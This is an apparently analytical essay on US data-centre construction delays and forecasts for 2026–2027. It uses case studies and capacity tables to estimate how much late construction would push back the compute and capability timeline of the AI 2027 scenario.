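| Basis | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All announced projects | 10 late out of 20 | 50% |
| All announced capacity | 4.5 GW late out of 10 | 45% |
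| Capacity under construction in January | 0.5 GW late out of 6 | 8% |
| The analyst's forecast | 0.1 GW less than 5.6 | 2% |

All four percentages are correct. The first two are more useful to a customer deciding whether to trust a new announcement. For an AI scenario, the important figure is the 5.5 GW that opens, and calculating it from any of the percentages requires that percentage's denominator.

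SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* starts from a list of 168 projects, totalling 11 GW, that the market research firm IIR Energy expected in September 2025 to open by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW opened on time, so half of the listed capacity was late. But about 10 GW opened across the whole market, because projects missing from the list added 5.3 GW. (These figures don't quite match, since the two parts add up to 10.8 GW.) A forecast of 11 GW for the whole market would therefore have been only about 10% too high.

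Much of the 5.3 GW was probably already under construction when IIR Energy made its list, because few builders could have started and finished that much within ten months. IIR Energy's dates can also be too late. SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 Operational* reports that the first hall at Helios, a converted Bitcoin mine, opened in early July 2026, almost five months before the date in the database.

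The most optimistic dates were easy to spot because SynMax had estimated the earliest date each listed project could finish. Developers had promised to finish 2.2 GW before those dates, and 99% of it was late.

### How building got faster while more announcements failed

SynMax also studied 138 projects due in 2025. They totalled 9 GW, about 82% of the roughly 11 GW it estimates the US added that year. Among projects that broke ground, the median build was five months shorter than in earlier planning models. Large campuses, which made up 94% of the sample, were often built at least as fast as smaller sites, although planners had usually allowed them extra time. SynMax credits standard modular designs and better-organised supply chains for the speed.

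The improvement may be smaller than five months. SynMax describes it as the gap between older planning assumptions and the 2025 results, so some of it could come from assumptions that were already too pessimistic. SynMax also left extreme delays and Meta's unusually fast tents out of the median.

Projects that never break ground don't affect the median. Developers at first said that nearly 600 projects, with more than 30 GW of capacity, would open in 2026. By April, SynMax considered only about 200 of them, with around 10 GW, likely to open that year.

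Suppose developers announce ten data centres one year, break ground on eight and take 24 months to build each. A few years later they announce 40, break ground on ten and take 19 months to build each. They now build more data centres and finish each one faster, but the share of announcements that fail has risen from 20% to 75%.

Announcements have multiplied partly because they are easy to make. Latitude Media reports that developers often announce several projects at once and continue with whichever gets permits and power first, so an abandoned site may not mean that a planned data centre has been lost. SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* suggests that some companies may be using 2027 as a "strategic placeholder" that makes them look like leaders in AI without committing them to anything soon. Other developers seriously try to build but fail to get power, money or local approval.

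The failures could be one reason the median has improved. Projects that break ground have usually secured their workers, equipment and financing, according to Business Report. If poorly prepared developers now fail before breaking ground, the remaining projects will be faster on average, even if no individual builder has become faster.

### Ordinary delays at Nebius and Core Scientific

A project can also be late after it has a site, a customer and a construction crew. DataOne, the developer of Nebius's New Jersey campus, missed both its original date and its revised dates. The table combines dates from Knuhtsen and colleagues with a drone survey in SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report*.

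| Date | Promised or announced | Visible or estimated progress |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September, 100 MW by December | |
| June 2025 | Delivery moved to August | |
| September 2025 | An executive calls delivery imminent | Workers are installing chillers for the first 25 MW |
| October 2025 | | First 25 MW delivered |
| December 2025 | 100 MW due by the end of the month | About 25 MW has power |
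| January or February 2026 | | First 50 MW complete |
| 25 June 2026 | | First 50 MW building running at partial load, second still under construction |

How late the first building was depends on which target date is used. It was six or seven months behind the original four-month schedule, four or five months behind the September date, and roughly two to four months behind the 31 October date that IIR Energy listed. By SynMax's three-month standard, it could count as either late or on time.

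A bigger problem for the rest of the campus is the air permit for its on-site gas plant, which Nebius was struggling to get in June 2026, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Nebius has agreed to deliver computing to Microsoft in nine stages, and seven of them depend on the plant opening in 2026.

Several ordinary problems delayed Core Scientific's project in Denton, Texas. In late 2024 the company planned to start delivering buildings with power at Denton and other sites by mid-2025 to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Core Scientific then decided to add 70 MW at Denton, ran into permit problems and had to redesign equipment for a new generation of Nvidia chips. It then promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025. By mid-2025 it was also reporting delays from weather and construction, and Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding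 transformer made the delays worse.

On 29 October 2025, satellite images showed several Denton buildings with no chillers. SemiAnalysis concluded that Core Scientific would miss the year-end target and warned its clients before CoreWeave reported its results. Its model then already included the delay, so later revisions didn't need to account for it. This is one reason a forecast can stay almost unchanged in a year when many developers miss their announced dates.

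### How much opened in 2026

The US has no official count of new data centres that could settle the dispute. The government publishes monthly data on power plants but, as SynMax notes, nothing equivalent for data centres. Estimates differ even for existing US capacity, which SynMax's *Vulcan Monthly Update* puts at 37 GW and S&P Global put at 62 GW in March 2026.

The next table adds two estimates for 2025, one from Jefferies (reported in BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*) and one from Sightline (reported in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*). The figures cover all data centres, not only those for AI.

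| Firm | Added in 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynMax | About 11 GW | 14–16 GW expected | Low 20s of GW expected |
| SemiAnalysis | | 21 GW expected | |
| IIR Energy | | 21 GW scheduled | 37 GW scheduled |
| Jefferies | 8.9 GW | 24 GW scheduled | |
| Sightline | Nearly 6 GW worldwide | 12 GW scheduled in the US | 21.5 GW scheduled in the US |

In July, SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* argued that SemiAnalysis and IIR Energy were too optimistic about 2026. The land for about 2 GW of the 21 GW had not been cleared, and several more gigawatts would have to be built faster than the median project to be ready in 2026.

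The final total for 2026 is not yet known, but the count to the end of June favours SynMax's range. If the 10 GW in that count opened evenly between early September and the end of June, about 6 GW of it opened in 2026. Builders would then have to open another 8 to 10 GW in the second half of the year to reach SynMax's range, or 15 GW to reach 21 GW. Opening 15 GW would take 2.5 GW a month, two and a half times the earlier pace. Builders are probably speeding up, but such a large jump is unlikely.

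SynMax's forecast is therefore the most likely to be closest, although its forecasts have been less consistent than it suggests. It wrote in July that it had predicted 14 to 16 GW since January, but its April report gave around 10 GW. SynMax also produced the count that supports its forecast.

Sightline's delay rate may prove about right for the projects on its list, since half of the capacity on IIR Energy's list was late. But Sightline's list was a poor guide to how much US capacity would open in 2026. If 30 to 50% of its 12 GW were late, only 6 to 8.4 GW would open, about half of what SynMax expects. SemiAnalysis was right to reject the claim that half of the year's data centres were disappearing. But if SynMax is right, SemiAnalysis's forecast of 21 GW is 5 to 7 GW too high, even though the firm has revised it little.

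### The outlook for 2027

Business Report writes that about 20 GW of the 37 GW IIR Energy listed for 2027 had no cleared land on 4 August 2026. The median project takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, so one that started clearing land that day would finish in February 2028. By comparison, half of the projects promised for the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, according to SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem*.

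The size of the gap is uncertain. SynMax's *Placing the Bust*, using data from 14 August, reports that 14 GW, or 39% of the 2027 total, had no cleared land. Crews could not have cleared sites for 6 GW in the ten days between the two counts, so the counts must be based on different rules or lists of projects.

SynMax expects completions in the low 20s of gigawatts. On the August 4 count, 17 GW of the 2027 projects had cleared land. If 5 to 7 GW also slips from 2026 into 2027, and IIR Energy's list does not already include it, the total is 22 to 24 GW. Some of the 17 GW will probably slip into 2028, while a few fast builders could still start late and finish in time. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that Goldman Sachs expects 50 to 60% of planned capacity to open over the next two years. Applied to the 37 GW, that would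 be about 19 to 22 GW, which is similar to SynMax's forecast.

Dean's forecast implies that the US will add 11 GW for AI alone in 2026 and 27 GW in 2027. SynMax's 14 to 16 GW would cover the 2026 figure if AI used at least 70 to 80% of the new capacity. In 2027, new capacity in the low 20s of GW would fall short of Dean's figure even if every new data centre ran only AI.

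## What the cases share and how far they move a scenario's dates

The US will probably add less data centre capacity in 2027 than *AI 2027* implies. Whether that delays the scenario by weeks or years depends partly on why sites are late and what their owners can do about it.

| Site and milestone | Promised or forecast | Actual or current date | Slippage | Main cause | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
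| Colossus 2, 1 GW | February 2026 | April to June 2026 | 1–4 months | Unfinished power and cooling | Existing building, turbines without permits |
| New Carlisle, 1 GW | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months | Unknown | Overlapping permits and site work |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | Mid-2026 | November 2026 (estimate) | About 4 months | Testing and chip installation | Prefabricated parts, travelling crews |
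| Nebius, New Jersey, first 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4–5 months | Late equipment, slow fit-out | Prefabricated shell |
| Core Scientific, Denton | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 (projection) | About 6 months | Redesign for new chips, permits, weather | Customer's other sites |
| Project Blue, first operation | 2027 | 2028 | Weeks to nearly 2 years | Refusal of city water | Closed-loop cooling, wells |
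| Project Jupiter, first power | Late 2026 | 2027 to 2029 | Months to over 2 years | Gas pipeline, air permit | Fuel cells, perhaps trucked gas |
| Digital Gateway | No opening date | Cancelled July 2026 | Whole project | Voided zoning | None on that site |

Projects already well into construction slipped by one to six months, while those that still needed water, gas, an air permit or valid zoning could be delayed by years or never be built.

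Epoch AI's forecasts give a second measure of ordinary slippage. In November 2025 it expected five US sites to pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026, and all five were late. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene reached it up to four months late. Meta's Prometheus, due in May, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta, due in March, still had not reached 1 GW in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates their IT power at 676 and 636 MW, which is less than 1 GW of facility power even at its higher conversion ratio of 1.4. Part of that shortfall may come from revised estimates of the two sites' size rather than slow construction.

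### What recurs, and where the cases differ

The building shell rarely causes the delay. At Abilene, Denton and the Nebius campus, the buildings stood for months while crews installed chillers, tested systems or waited for chips. Epoch AI estimates that Denton had only 40,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and projected 250,000 for the end of June 2026. A scenario that counts a data centre as running once its building has a roof will therefore date its opening several months too early.

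Removing one bottleneck often exposes another. Oracle replaced Project Jupiter's turbines to get an air permit, but then the lack of a pipeline delayed both the gas supply and the permit hearing. Beale switched from Tucson's water to closed-loop cooling, and Amazon reportedly left because of the new cooling. The same may happen across the industry. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, suggest that the shortage could move from buildings to chips.

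A late site also reduces the total by less than its full capacity, because customers spread their computing over many sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues predicted the delay at Denton but still expected CoreWeave, the customer there, to reach the 1.7 GW it had forecast for the end of 2026, because its other sites were on time. Another company can also take over a site that a customer drops, as Microsoft did with the land for the Abilene expansion when OpenAI dropped it.

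The cases differ most in how much the developer had secured before it promised a date. Large companies can also spend money to solve problems that would stop a newcomer, though this does little when a council can vote against the project. Meta is paying for a power plant that the utility Entergy will build and run for it, and some companies buy transformers from Chinese manufacturers to avoid the queue at Western ones. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year.

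### How late would *AI 2027* be?

Dean's forecast implies that the US will add 27 GW for AI in 2027, or 2.25 GW a month. SynMax expects total US completions in the low 20s of gigawatts. At 22 GW, the US would end the year 5 GW short of Dean's forecast, a delay of 2.2 months at the forecast's pace.

This is a lower bound, because SynMax counts all data centres and Dean counts only those for AI. BloombergNEF (BNEF) expects AI to use more than half of total US capacity. Its share of new capacity should be higher, since much of the existing capacity was built for ordinary cloud computing. JLL expects worldwide capacity to double between 2026 and 2030, adding nearly 100 GW, while AI's share of workloads rises from about a quarter to perhaps half. If AI's share of capacity is similar to its share of workloads, AI capacity would grow from about 25 GW to 100 GW and account for three-quarters of the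 additions.

| New US capacity in 2027 | Share used for AI | Short of 27 GW by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GW | 100% | 3 GW | 1.3 |
| 22 GW | 100% | 5 GW | 2.2 |
| 20 GW | 100% | 7 GW | 3.1 |
| 26 GW | 75% | 7.5 GW | 3.3 |
| 22 GW | 75% | 10.5 GW | 4.7 |
| 22 GW | 50% | 16 GW | 7.1 |

The 26 GW is calculated from Goldman Sachs forecasts. In May, the bank's *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecast about 95 GW of US capacity by the end of 2027, including 36 GW added that year. In October, the bank raised its forecast for the end of 2026 to 64 GW and lowered its forecast for the end of 2027 to 90 GW, according to the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 in *美国数据中心抵制声浪愈演愈烈？* (2026). That leaves 26 GW to be added in 2027, still more than the 19 to 22 GW suggested by applying Goldman's on-time rates to IIR Energy's list.

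Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast 43 GW for 2027, apparently worldwide, compared with Dean's 33 GW. They count more than 24 GW in advanced construction at just 40 campuses, most of which already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. Sites that far along in October 2026 should open in 2027 even if they slip by six months. If their forecast is right and most of the capacity is for AI, construction will not delay the scenario.

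The months in the table show how far behind the scenario the US would be on 31 December 2027. Catching up would take longer than that if builders remained slower than the scenario assumes. If they built 22 GW a year, all for AI, they would need 2.7 months to build the missing 5 GW. If only half of the 22 GW were for AI, they would need 17 months to build the missing 16 GW.

### Counting computers instead of gigawatts

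The calculation above also assumes that the US enters 2027 with the capacity Dean expected. Epoch AI's earlier estimate that all US AI data centres would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, far below Dean's 50 GW, now looks too low. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, most of them American, already have 20.4 GW of facility power, and in September the 86 sites it then covered had only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. If the 99 sites have about half of the world's AI power, the world total is around 40 GW. Dean expected 29 GW at the end of 2026.

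However, a gigawatt currently runs fewer computers than the scenario assumes, so more power does not mean more computing than Dean forecast. Abilene needs about 1.2 kilowatts of facility power per H100-equivalent, while Dean assumed 0.7 for 2026 and 0.55 for 2027. Newer chips should narrow the difference.

A comparison in H100-equivalents avoids this problem and leaves out data centres that aren't for AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. Dean had forecast 18 million. The stock has to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year to reach Dean's 100 million by the end of 2027. It tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI considers two- to threefold growth plausible for 2026.

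The world reaches 100 million chips about four months early if the stock triples each year, and about eight months late if it only doubles. With doubling, the delay grows to about 13 months if chips take six months to start work, because only 12 million would then have been running at the end of 2025. This is a better test than the one based on gigawatts, but both suggest a delay of months, or possibly none.

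### The leading company's 10 GW

The scenario is closest to reality on the size of its leading company. OpenBrain has 2 GW in late 2025, and OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of that year. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, compared with 6 GW for OpenBrain in the web edition. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts.

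OpenBrain adds 4 GW during 2027 and ends the year with 10 GW. If OpenAI grows evenly from 5.5 GW at the start of 2027 to 12 GW at the end, it passes 10 GW in September, more than three months before OpenBrain does. If it starts with 5 GW and adds only as much as it did in 2026, it ends the year with about 8 GW. That is 2 GW short, or about six months of growth at OpenBrain's rate.

With 10 GW at the end of 2027, OpenAI could probably run about 16 million H100-equivalents, near the bottom of Dean's range of 15 to 20 million. This assumes that computing per gigawatt keeps rising by about a third a year, as it did in 2025, when OpenAI's power tripled and its computing grew about fourfold.

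A company can reach these totals even if national construction falls behind, because it can take a larger share of what exists. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 from xAI. But a company's share can't grow indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing between them and grow a third faster than the total, which would give them about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry builds.

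### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

In 2025 Epoch AI published an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho that construction would slow AI progress well before 2030. Larger investments run into constraints that take longer to overcome:

| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
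| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead time here runs from planning a project to releasing the AI model it makes possible, and it grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in computing. Edelman and Ho also expect investors to wait to see what each expansion earns before paying for one perhaps ten times larger, so the delays add up. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

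The size of the effect is uncertain. Their main estimate is that lead times grow by a year per tenfold increase, but near the end they suggest the growth might be "4 months instead of 8 months."

The record so far supports the claim about lead times but not the predicted slowdown. xAI had 100,000 chips running at Colossus 1 about four months after work began. Colossus 2 took about 15 months to reach roughly eleven times as much computing power, so a tenfold increase did add nearly a year. But xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 eleven days after Colossus 1 reached 200,000 chips, without waiting for results.

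Because companies overlap their projects in this way, the largest site has kept growing. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 5.1. A September analysis found that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months, or about 2.3-fold a year, with computing capacity growing faster than power because chips improved. Spending has not slowed either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

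A harder test comes in 2027. Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year. Colossus 2 now has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch projected 3.5 million at a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. Even on schedule, Hyperion would be about four months behind the seven-month trend. If both sites slip as much as the five gigawatt-scale sites did in 2026, the largest site's capacity will not grow for well over a year. Edelman and Ho's five-year delay is too pessimistic for 2026, but their argument could still hold once companies need new chip factories, which take longer to build than any data centre in this comparison.

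### From late computers to late capabilities

A three-month delay in new computing capacity may delay AI capabilities by less than three months, because researchers can get more from existing chips by improving algorithms, and a company can move chips from customers to research. In Dean's forecast, the leading company uses 20% of its computing to serve customers in early 2027 and 13% at the end of the year. Cutting that share further would free some chips for research, but the company would lose revenue it needs for the next data centres.

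Site delays in 2027 would mainly affect the steps after the March coding milestone, when experiments use up to 35% of the company's computing. In Dean's account, the model behind that milestone starts training in April 2026, mostly on computers that are already running.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) try to measure the link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a human would need for the software tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

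In their model, computing contributes twice. More training computing makes a model more capable directly, and more computing for experiments leads to better algorithms, which make the training more effective. OpenAI's computing and the time horizon both grew at steady rates over those years, from which they derive a simple rule:

**Future growth in time horizon = future growth in computing × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in computing)**

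If computing grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. OpenAI's own forecast shows its spending growth slowing from about 2028. On that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the month-long milestone would come seven years later than if the trend continued. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

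The same rule applies to a smaller slowdown. If a company's computing triples each year instead of quadrupling, it grows at 79% of its former speed on a logarithmic scale. A milestone that was 12 months away would then take about 15 months, and one that was 24 months away would take about 30.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of computing. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon, although the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. When they allowed for diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model changed little, since halving the growth in computing still cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%.

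The model's biggest assumption is that computing, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve AI ever faster without more chips. *AI 2027* depends on AI doing the research, so someone who accepts that scenario would expect a shorter delay than the model gives. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, takes a middle position. It predicts that limits on computing will slow the trend somewhat, that better algorithms will make up part of the loss, and that AI will automate much of AI research once it can do tasks that take people tens of hours.

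Even in *AI 2027*, where AI researchers are abundant, experiments need chips, so a delay in computing would still delay capabilities. If computing fell a few months behind in 2027, capabilities would probably be delayed by no more than that, and quite possibly by less. A lasting fall in the growth rate of computing would matter much more.

### Splitting the work between sites

A company that can't get one enormous site may be able to train a model across several smaller ones. Dean expects the largest training runs to spread over two or three data centres. By Dean's figures, the run from April 2026 to March 2027 uses an average of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has, so it would already need at least two sites.

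The need for a single giant site may then decline. Dean divides training into pre-training, which builds the basic model, and post-training, which improves it through practice and feedback. Dean puts post-training at 90% or more of training from 2027. Pre-training would use only about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would fit in two of Abilene's eight buildings. Much of post-training consists of running copies of the model on practice tasks, and different sites can do this separately.

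Training across campuses is still uncommon, and the demonstrations Epoch AI knows of were all below the largest scale. The sites need fast links to exchange results, and a fault at one can delay the others if they work in step. Dean also expects security concerns to discourage companies from copying their best models to more locations. Most importantly, splitting a cluster doesn't reduce the total power, chips or electricians it needs. It replaces one very difficult approval with several easier ones, any of which can fail.

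### Using AI to build faster

AI could speed up construction most in work done on a computer, such as drafting permit applications, finding a better building schedule or revising a design. At Abilene, a redesign limited the delay from an equipment change.

How much time this saves depends on the critical path. In the worked example with on-site power, cutting three months from planning and permits shortens the lead time from 39 months to 36, but only if the turbines also arrive three months sooner. With grid power, the same cut saves nothing because the utility still needs four years. AI also can't shorten a legal notice period or persuade a county that doesn't want a data centre. Edelman and Ho mention that robots might eventually speed up construction but call this very speculative.

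In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder appears in March 2027, when builders must already have started nearly every site due that year. It could help finish those sites, and might bring forward the ones due in 2028 and 2029.

### How to check another scenario

The same method works for any scenario that gives a date and an amount of computing. The example here is Aschenbrenner's 10 GW training cluster for 2028.

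1. Work out the capacity that someone still has to build. Convert chips into facility power, using the power per chip at recent sites, and subtract what is already running. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of IT power, or about 1.7 GW of facility power, so even its owner would need more than 8 GW extra.

2. Subtract the building time from the deadline to get the latest date for breaking ground. For this cluster, that is December 2027 even if building takes only 12 months.

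3. List the sites that could meet the date. Count a site if construction is visible, or if the developer has at least two of land, power and permits. The five largest planned sites that Epoch AI tracks would together have about 11 GW of facility power by 2028. They belong to five different owners, and OpenAI, which has the use of two of them, would get at most about 5 GW.

4. Estimate the labour. At Abilene's rate of about 4,000 hours of electrical work per megawatt, 8 GW takes 16,000 electrician-years, or about 2% of US electricians for a year. The country has enough, but one rural county would have to bring in nearly all of them.

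5. List each missing approval, who decides on it, and whether the developer could redesign the project to avoid it. A 10 GW cluster would probably need approvals from several communities. The political risk has also grown. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned US capacity faces new risk after the November elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

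6. Give a range of delay instead of a single date. For a site under construction with power and permits, add two to eight months. If a major approval is missing, add one to three years, and leave the site out of the pessimistic case. For projects that exist only as announcements, use a steep discount. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) expects about 25% of the planned power at proposed sites above 100 MW to be used. It assumes that half of the proposals get built and that half of those reach their planned power. The discount may be slightly too steep, since a site that falls short still uses some power.

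If the largest site's power keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach the 10 GW of Aschenbrenner's cluster around the end of 2028. But the largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with about 2.7 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's list of sites is a better guide than the trend, because a 10 GW campus would be hard to hide and would need to break ground within a year to be ready by the end of 2028. If no company has started one by December 2027, the cluster will arrive in 2029 at the earliest, unless someone links several campuses together.
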